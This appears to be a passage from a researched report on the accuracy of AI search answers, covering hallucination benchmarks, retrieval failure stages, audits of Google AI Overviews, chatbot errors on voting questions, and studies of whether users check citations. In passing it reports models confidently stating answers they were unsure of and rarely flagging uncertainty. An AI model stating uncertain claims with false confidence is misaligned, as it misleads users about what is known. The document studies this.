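| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable would rank first on an ordinary exam, but Gemini may be the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, since it gave about a quarter as many wrong ones.

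Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals. Fable's rate works out at about 69%, although only about 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest rate, at 4%.

Anthropic's models have shown a similar pattern through the year. In April, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a hard internal question set correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's report. In June, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall in the Artificial Analysis test but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than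 Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Ignorance is only one cause of the wrong answers. In its July report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This fits the argument about incentives, because the model had some signal of its uncertainty but didn't convey it to the reader.

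### How retrieval fails, stage by stage

Looking things up should solve the problem of rare facts, since the system needs to find only one page that contains the fact. But each stage of RAG can introduce its own errors.

Suppose Dr. Jane Moss, a skin specialist in Leeds, used to accept anyone but since June has accepted only people with a referral from a family doctor. Someone asks, "Is Dr. Jane Moss in Leeds taking new patients?"

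The system first rephrases the question as search terms. If it drops "Leeds" and searches for "Dr Jane Moss new patients", it will look for every Jane Moss in the country.

Next it retrieves pages, including a 2023 directory entry that lists Dr. Moss as open to all. Her clinic's notice from June ranks too low to be included. An answer based on the directory would be grounded but false, and a reader who clicked the link would find that the page supported it. The page could also be synthetic text that nobody had checked.

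Suppose instead that the system finds the clinic's notice, which reads, "Dr. Moss is accepting new patients. All appointments require a referral." The system usually cuts pages into pieces and gives the model only the pieces that best match the question. If it cuts the notice between the two sentences, the model may receive only the first.

When the model writes the answer, it may drop the referral requirement to keep it short, even if the model has the whole notice. It may also mix up two people with the same name. If the search turned up a surgeon in Bristol named Jane Moss who retired last year, the model could wrongly write that Dr. Moss in Leeds has retired and isn't taking patients.

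On 28 May 2026, a Munich court granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google, as Vetrugno (2026) describes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. An AI Overview had wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the Overview had confused the publisher with other companies suspected of fraud. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error "entity conflation", in which true facts about one company become a false answer about another.

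Last, the system attaches citations. An answer may correctly say that patients need a referral to see Dr. Moss but link to the clinic's home page, which doesn't support the claim because it gives only an address and opening hours.

The failures leave different traces, so a reader would need to do different things to catch them:

| What went wrong | Is the claim true? | Does the cited page back it? | How a reader could catch it |
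|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated directory entry | No | Yes | Look for a newer source |
| Two people merged | No | Only for the other person | Check who the page is about |
| Referral requirement dropped | Only in part | Only in part | Read the rest of the page |
| Wrong link attached | Yes | No | Compare the sentence with the page |

### What search improves

Search gives a model access to rare and recent facts it never learned, and gives the reader sources to check. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) separately tests how well models answer from memory, with search, from supplied documents, and about images. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall in December 2025, averaged 68.8% across the four tests.

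The model scored 69.0% when it was given the documents and didn't have to search for them, so finding the right text isn't enough to guarantee a grounded answer. It scored 46.1% on images, so its scores from memory and with search must have averaged about 80%. The tests use different questions, so the gap between two scores doesn't measure how much search would help on any one question.

Errors fell more with search than without it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test. On SimpleQA Verified, another test of memory, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. Newer models have since replaced both.

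Better sources don't guarantee a faithful answer. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages, and that the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the Overviews reported them. A company could therefore restrict its system to reputable sites and still have to fix the writing and citation stages.

### Second checks and longer searches

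One way to catch errors is to have a model check the answer before anyone sees it. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version in their 2026 paper. They put each SimpleQA question to a model twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The scores with and without a one-point penalty imply these results:

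| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also discarded some right answers, so all four models did worse under ordinary scoring. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the check improved every model's score. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything.

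Agreement is weak evidence of truth, though. A model can make the same mistake twice, and two different models will make the same mistake if they both use the 2023 directory entry for Dr. Moss. A checker that compares each sentence with its citation would flag the link to the clinic's home page but accept the directory entry, because the entry does support the answer.

Checking answers is also easier in research than in live search, because researchers can give the checker the correct answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), for example, the grading model compares answers with a list of correct ones. Nobody can give a search product such a list for the questions people type in.

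A longer search can do more because it can bring in new evidence. An agent could notice that the directory entry is three years old, look for the clinic's own site, and run a separate search to check whether the retired surgeon is the same person. Anthropic reported that several agents working together scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, a test of facts that take a lot of browsing to find, according to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. They outperformed every single-agent version.

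That strong result makes old claims about what search systems can't find look dated. But BrowseComp questions have known answers, and many questions people ask don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is still avoidable because a model can abstain. An agent that has searched for an hour and found nothing needs to report that, and *To Answer or to Abstain* proposes training search agents with the choice between answering and abstaining in mind.

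*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer tells people where to find reliable information. If no page shows whether Dr. Moss is taking new patients, the most useful reply is probably the clinic's phone number.

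## How often are generated answers wrong or unsupported?

Published error rates for generated answers range from 0% to 94%. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things, though products also differ. They may check whether a claim is true, whether its cited source supports it, or whether that source is generally reliable, and a claim can pass one of these checks but fail another.

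In 2025 the BBC asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot whether to worry about bird flu. Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The source was reliable, but the claim was almost 20 years out of date. This example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

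A claim can also be true without being mentioned in any of the cited pages. A stranger's Facebook post is an unreliable source even when it happens to be right.

An error rate for one of these properties therefore can't be used as the rate for another. If 11% of claims lack support, the share that are false could be higher or lower. Even when 91% of answers are correct, readers may not be able to confirm that many from the links.

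### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang published an early audit of AI search products in 2023. About 25% of the citations they checked didn't support the sentence beside them, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Companies have since replaced the models behind those products several times, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

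In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

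The tools rarely indicated that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, flagged uncertainty 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception and declined more questions than it answered. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more excerpts correctly than the cheaper versions but also misidentified more, because they declined less often.

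People rarely ask chatbots to trace an excerpt, so these numbers are weak evidence about how often ordinary answers are false. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers. A tool that couldn't read an article was unlikely to identify it, though it could have reported that it couldn't find the source.

The EBU and BBC study is closer to normal use. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

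The journalists' 45% figure includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, with accuracy in 20%, and with missing context in 14%. Gemini did much worse overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. But all four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Gemini did worse overall because of its citations, which had significant problems in 72% of its answers.

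The rate of significant issues also varied with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Outdated information was a common fault. When asked in late May who the pope was, Copilot named Francis, and in the same reply gave the date of his death in April.

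Two features of the design may have raised the rates. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it gives the assistant more chances to cite badly. The journalists also knew they were rating AI output, and their employers are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their work. When the study was published, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no new round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

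### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit of a deployed product. In March and April 2026, they typed 55,393 trending queries from the United States into Google, each in a browser with no history, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They then downloaded the pages that each Overview cited, typically about eight.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did the checking in two stages. It first split each Overview into *atomic claims*, single factual assertions that can be checked alone. It then compared every claim with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited and assigned one of five labels:

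| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time, but for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | One page with 2023, another with 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A statement that it loops round without entering orbit | 2.7% |
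| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella music festival are on sale at a site called AXS | No mention of AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. This count is lenient. A stricter judge might also reject the vague claims, which would raise the rate to 15.4%. A claim also passes if any of the cited pages supports it, even if the page linked beside it does not, so a reader who checks only the nearest link would probably find more claims unsupported.

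Claims missing from every page were about 2.6 times as common as claims contradicted by a page. The contradictions are more troubling because the Overview conflicts with its own source, and a person who reads only the Overview can't detect this.

### Can a model check a model?

An audit that uses one language model to judge another needs a human check, and Xu and colleagues ran one on each stage. Two people reviewed the 1,379 claims that Grok had extracted from 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty, none of them invented. But Grok had missed 273 facts, about one in six, and nobody knows whether the facts it missed in the full collection were supported.

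Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind. After settling their few disagreements with each other, they agreed with 98 of the labels, including all 60 that were "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". The other two labels were too generous.

That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even when reviewers found no mistakes in a label's 20 verdicts, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%. This uncertainty matters most for the "clear" label, which covers almost 83,000 claims. Reviewers disagreed with one of the 20 "clear" verdicts they checked. If Grok were wrong that often across the whole label, about 4,100 claims would have weaker support than their label suggests.

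Other errors instead inflate the unsupported rate. Xu and colleagues didn't download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim supported only by a YouTube video would have counted as unsupported. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that every contradicted or omitted claim was supported if its Overview cited at least one such site. The unsupported rate then fell from 11.0% to about 5.3%. This assumption is extremely generous, so the true rate is probably between the two.

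Live information also made support hard to measure. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category had support, but most of those queries were about the weather. An Overview might have correctly given the temperature at noon, while the crawler downloaded the forecast page hours or days later, after the number had changed. School closures had the same effect on a smaller scale. Without the live queries that Xu and colleagues could identify, support in the other 18 categories ranged from 85.9% for shopping to 94.8% for health.

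The health figure is encouraging, but it comes from no more than 74 Overviews. Sport accounted for 51% of the queries and health for 0.5%, because trending searches are mostly about matches and celebrities. The audit also covers only one country and searches without a personal history. It can't show how well AI Overviews answer questions about a rare disease or an obscure tax rule.

### From claims to whole answers

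A rate of 11% per claim sounds modest, but people read whole answers, and an average Overview contains about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the rest, the chance that an Overview contained no unsupported claim would be:

(1 − 0.11)¹³ ≈ 0.22

Only 22% of Overviews would then be fully supported. In fact, 41.9% were, or 3,141 of the 7,491 that Xu and colleagues could check. The other 4,350 contained all 10,816 unsupported claims, an average of about 2.5 each.

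The actual share of fully supported Overviews is higher than independent errors would predict, partly because unsupported claims cluster. An Overview about the weather may have nearly every number unsupported, while one about an Oscar winner has no unsupported claims. The number of claims also matters. Some Overviews contained only a few, while one contained 64. An Overview with four claims would have a 63% chance of being fully supported even if errors were independent.

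In the median Overview, the cited pages backed 93% of the claims, and only 205 Overviews (2.7%) had support for fewer than half. But 58% contained at least one claim that the cited pages didn't back, and nothing on the screen marked the unsupported claims, so readers would have had to check any sentence they wanted to rely on.

### Are the cited sources any good?

Xu and colleagues also scored the reliability of the sites that Overviews cite, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000 on this scale, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same pages. The Overviews' sources scored higher in all 19 categories, though the lead was too small to be certain in three of them. The cited sites that were missing from the first page of results scored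 slightly higher than the rest.

Much of the lead comes from social media. Sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit supplied 14% of the links in Overviews and 50% of the ordinary links. A modern results page is long, with about 32 links on average in this collection, and many of the lower ones lead to videos and posts. People mostly look at the top, and there the comparison changes:

| Ordinary results included | Average score of Overview sources | Average score of ordinary results |
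|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The Overview scores vary a little between rows because not every query had a scored site in each range. The typical source of an AI Overview was slightly less reliable than the top search result but more reliable than results further down. The scores cover only 60% of the Overview links and 49% of the ordinary ones, since nobody had rated the others.

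In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo found the opposite, that AI Overviews cite less credible sources, on average, than ordinary search returns. Xu and colleagues point out that Aral's team sorted sites into broad classes, which can put a careful newspaper and a partisan outlet in the same class. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues repeated their own comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the database Aral's team had used. A different kind of reliability measure, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no clear difference.

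The remaining possible explanations are differences in the queries and the dates. Aral's team used a fixed list of queries and took its snapshots earlier, when Google showed Overviews less widely. Grossman and colleagues, who collected their main data in December 2025, also reported less favorable findings. Generative search drew less often than ordinary Google results on popular, government and educational sites, and more often on sites that Google owns. On politically sensitive questions, it relied on less credible sources. It seems safest to conclude that source quality depends heavily on the question, and that neither side has shown a general advantage.

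### Asking the same question again

Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and compared the links. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sources two lists share by the number of different sources in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Source lists score from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. AI Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18. AI Overviews and Gemini averaged 0.11, although Google builds both on related models. Someone who asks all three Google products the same question will mostly get different sources from each.

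Each product can also give inconsistent answers. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews changed more than ordinary search results did, both when they ran the same queries twice and when they made small edits to the wording.

Xu and colleagues could measure changes over days because popular queries often trended more than once. They compared 17,867 pairs of successive searches for the same query on different dates. In 96% of pairs, Google showed an Overview either both times or neither time. But when both searches produced one, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. The average similarity of the links was 0.157, which is about two links in common for two Overviews with eight links each.

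Inconsistent answers aren't necessarily wrong, since news changes from day to day and two different sets of pages can both be good. But a person who returns to check yesterday's answer will almost never find it, and a friend who searches for the same thing may read something else. Inconsistency also limits what anyone can learn from a single test. The Tow Center ran each excerpt once per tool and warned that a repeat would probably give different outputs.

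The choice of queries matters just as much. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the real users' queries that Grossman and colleagues tried, but for 8.1% of trending ones. They appeared for 93.8% of the political queries, whereas Xu and colleagues saw them for 7.5% of trending searches about politics. The gap is probably because questions trigger Overviews far more often than keywords do. A third of the Overviews on sensitive questions took a stance, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's replies.

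### A harsher test of the same product

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for checking AI output, to test AI Overviews for accuracy as well as support. Oumi used the questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual test, which have known answers. In February 2026, about 91% of the Overviews were accurate.

Only 39% of the Overviews, however, were both correct and fully supported by their citations. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found a month or two later. The designs explain a good part of the gap:

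| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches | Hard factual questions |
| Text the checker saw | Every cited page in full | Only the passages that the links pointed to |
| Claims with support | 89% | 67% |
| Whole answers | 41.9% had support for every claim | 39% were correct and had support for every claim |

When Google links to a source, it often links to a particular passage, and Oumi checked the answer against only that passage. An answer could therefore be counted as unsupported even if the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page. This is a fair test of what a hurried reader would find, but it exaggerates how much the model made up. Oumi concedes that Google's model may have used other parts of the page.

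Oumi calls the claims it found unsupported "hallucinated", which goes further than the evidence. It also has a commercial interest in showing that people need its checker, and it describes a hand check of only 25 accurate Overviews. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other. This addresses the errors, but doesn't show that the questions resemble real searches.

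The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the most widely repeated conclusion, that an error rate of 9% would mean millions of wrong answers an hour at Google's scale. This estimate assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, which OpenAI deliberately made difficult.

### Voting and conspiracy theories

Questions about how to vote are a good test of search because they have official answers that change by place and date, and a wrong answer can cost someone a vote. Several groups tested chatbots on them before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The results differ widely:

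| Test | When | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error, on elections in general | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | Published September 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated, enough to mislead | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |

McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers the last of these. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put voters' questions to seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on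 the wrong day.

Error rates differed widely between products. Claude was wrong or out of date on a third of the voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. If each product received the same number of questions, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% for the other four, Perplexity and three Google products. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told McQue that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said the ordinary website gave comparable results.

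States United, an American group that works on election administration, studied ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in *AI and Elections* (2026). The study found no factual errors in 402 responses about three states. But partway through, Google began replying to many election queries with only a list of links. Those replies made no claims that could be wrong, so Google's perfect score partly reflects a decision not to answer.

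ChatGPT also gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 89% of cases, and mentioned the state's official election site in only 39% of its responses. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that 16% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete or unclear, and another 12% were inaccurate or outdated. ISD chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or might soon change, so the questions were harder than most voters would ask.

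Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. For the answers about elections, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a 36% error rate and a 90% failure rate on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". The 90% figure is the highest and also the hardest to interpret, because it combines inaccuracy, bias and poor choice of sources. An audit should measure accuracy and source selection separately.

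Searches about conspiracy theories can test how a system handles a question based on a false idea. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, researchers in Australia, collected Google results for a week in January 2026. They searched for "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather, and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. For each topic they used both neutral queries and ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

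The summary *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) reports that most Overviews for the believers' queries rejected the theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5% of the Overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The researchers suggest that the responses differ because some theories are more established than others. Chemtrails have been around since the 1990s, and Google demoted such material in its search results years ago after criticism.

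Google's answer boxes had this same problem with false presuppositions in 2021. The newer system handles them much better, but not reliably when the false idea is fairly new. For believers' queries, the ordinary search results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

### Do old results still apply?

Models improve so quickly that a company can dismiss almost any audit as a description of a product it no longer offers. That objection is largely justified for the 2023 audit and the Tow Center's test. Grok 3's 94% error rate, for example, is not a reliable measure of AI search in December 2026.

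Some groups have tested the same products twice, which gives a better idea of whether answers are improving. The BBC asked its questions in December 2024 and again in mid-2025. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, the overall improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. The comparison may also understate progress, because the BBC used paid versions of some products in the first round and free versions in the second.

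States United found error rates of 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google in autumn 2025 and no errors a few months later, though it tested six states in the first round and three in the second. Oumi tested AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. More of the answers were correct the second time. But the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder, so correct answers became harder to check. A better model may contain more knowledge, and so produce true statements that aren't on the pages it cites.

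NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). Over the same year, the EBU notes, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they answered, the share of responses repeating false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. So roughly half of the overall increase came from chatbots attempting questions they used to refuse, and the rest from worse answers.

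These results suggest that accuracy has improved since 2024, with some exceptions, but support for claims has not clearly improved. Google has released newer models since Xu and colleagues collected their data in the spring, so the 11% figure may already be out of date. But the voting test in October 2026 used current products and still found errors in one in seven answers. A company that wants to show that its latest system is better could repeat one of these audits and publish the results.

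### Compared with what?

An error rate means little without a comparison. People who don't read an AI Overview will read something else, which may also be wrong, and few of the audits measure how often it is.

The Tow Center's comparison of chatbots with ordinary search favors Google, because its researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The comparison shows that the chatbots often failed at something ordinary search can do easily, but not how the two compare on passages picked at random.

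Xu et al. and Grossman et al. compare the sources that each kind of search offers, and the Australian researchers looked at the ordinary results for the same queries. None of them measured how many false statements a person would read by opening the top three links. That number might well be higher than in the Overviews for the trending queries, where half of the ordinary links led to social media, but it would probably be lower for a voter whose top result is the state election office.

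Comparisons with human writers are scarcer still. The EBU's journalists rated only AI answers. If they had also rated summaries by reporters working to a deadline, without knowing which were which, they would surely have found significant issues in some of those too. Human authors also cite pages that don't quite support their claims. Human-written sources can also disagree, as in the *Good Grief* example from the audit by Xu and colleagues, where *The Hollywood Reporter* dated the film to 2023 and Netflix to 2024.

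The lack of a comparable error rate for search engines weakens any claim that generated answers are worse than what they replace. It is less of an excuse for unsupported citations, because a link beside a sentence implies that the page supports the sentence, while a list of search results implies only that the pages may be relevant. When the cited page doesn't support the sentence, the reader has been misinformed about the evidence, however often search engines lead people to wrong answers.

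## Do people check the answers, and what do they learn from them?

A wrong or unsupported claim does little harm if the reader opens the source and notices the problem. Most people don't open it, and in experiments many accept a wrong answer even when they could easily check it. But people who get a correct generated answer finish tasks much sooner than people who use a search engine, and make equally good choices, so checking everything would waste a lot of time.

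### How often people open the sources

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing for a month. They visited Google's results pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, looked at what people did next:

| Next action | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
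|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Left the browser for at least five seconds | 26% | 16% |

The rest searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't on the results page. Even without an Overview, most visits didn't lead to a click on a result.

Overviews appear more often for long queries and for questions, and some people click more than others. Chapekis and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which has roughly this form:

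log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Overview + query terms + u

Here p is the chance that a visit leads to a click on a result, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of a click. "Overview" is 1 if the page has an Overview and 0 if it doesn't. The query terms cover the query's length, whether it is a question, and whether it contains both a noun and a verb. They also let the difference in the odds associated with an Overview vary by kind of query. The last term, u, is a separate adjustment for each person.

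The estimate of b was −0.68, so for short keyword queries the odds of a click were about half as high with an Overview (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). A 15% chance of clicking is odds of about 0.18, and halving those gives 0.09, or a chance of about 8%, so the adjustments hardly changed the raw gap. The odds of leaving the browser were about 1.6 times as high with an Overview, but only about 1.2 times as high if the query was a question. Personal habit mattered more than either, as someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

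These figures don't prove that Overviews stop people from clicking, and Chapekis and colleagues don't claim they do. Google decides which queries get an Overview, and the regression can adjust only for how a query is worded, not for what the person wanted. "How tall is Mt. Fuji?" and "How hard is Mt. Fuji?" look almost the same in the data, but someone who asks the first may want only a number and not intend to open a page. If Google shows Overviews more often for such questions, searches with Overviews would lead to fewer clicks even if nobody read the Overviews. Overviews probably do reduce clicks, though, because a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, also found this effect.

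The 1% figure is probably too low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after people had seen them. They counted a click on a source only if it matched one of the first three links in the Overview on the collected page. The 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues found that the links in Overviews change a lot from one day to the next, so the count would miss some clicks on links that had since disappeared.

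People don't open many sources even when asked to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even ChatGPT's references, which got the most attention, had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poorer references. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots.

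### Who checks, and whether it helps

People may skip the sources because they already know enough to judge the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this more directly by making half of the answers wrong. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the same page. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

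One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, in India. The chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito, which isn't a single animal, so a careful reader could have suspected a mistake without looking anything up.

Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked whatever the chatbot told them, while others never checked. Participants' existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than any feature of the answer. The researchers saw both over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (doubting right ones). They also randomly assigned people to a chatbot with a warm style or a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm.

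Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This is only an association, because participants chose their own sources and may have searched the web for the questions they found hardest. They also earned 10 pence per question answered, which gave them little reason to spend several minutes checking. People with a medical or legal problem might put more effort into checking.

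Searching doesn't always correct a false belief, however. Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Kevin Aslett and co-authors in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Critics who want readers to return to lists of links therefore have to explain how readers will tell which links are good.

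### What makes an answer believable

Links can make people trust an answer even if they never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The text covered nine topics, including gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated it on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Li and Aral kept the text the same and randomly varied its label and the features around it.

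Adding references raised people's trust and their willingness to share the answer. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones, even though participants could click on them. References had a larger effect on people without a college degree. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, so the average may not apply to every search.

A broken link is the easiest kind of bad citation to catch, because the reader only has to click it. The unsupported claims in real AI Overviews are harder to catch, because the links usually lead to real pages and the reader has to read them to see that they don't support the claim. People who don't notice invented links are unlikely to notice unsupported claims.

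References also had a useful effect. People who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answer than people who saw the same answer without them. A short explanation of how the system works, taken from Google, had no effect on trust on average.

Coloured highlighting that showed where the model was uncertain lowered trust. Trust fell less when green highlighting also marked the passages where the model was confident. A company that wants people to like its answers therefore has a reason to show references and hide uncertainty.

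Participants also trusted identical text less when it was labeled as AI-generated. This result was less robust than the others, as it was the only one whose statistical significance changed in a further check. Still, it suggests that people don't trust text just because AI wrote it.

A summary can also change people's opinions even when it adds no information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A model wrote each summary from the results on the same page, so people without a summary had access to the same facts.

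People then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with the group that saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favourable, and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across millions of searches. Summaries of harms also moved people's intentions and support for policies by about a third of a point, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

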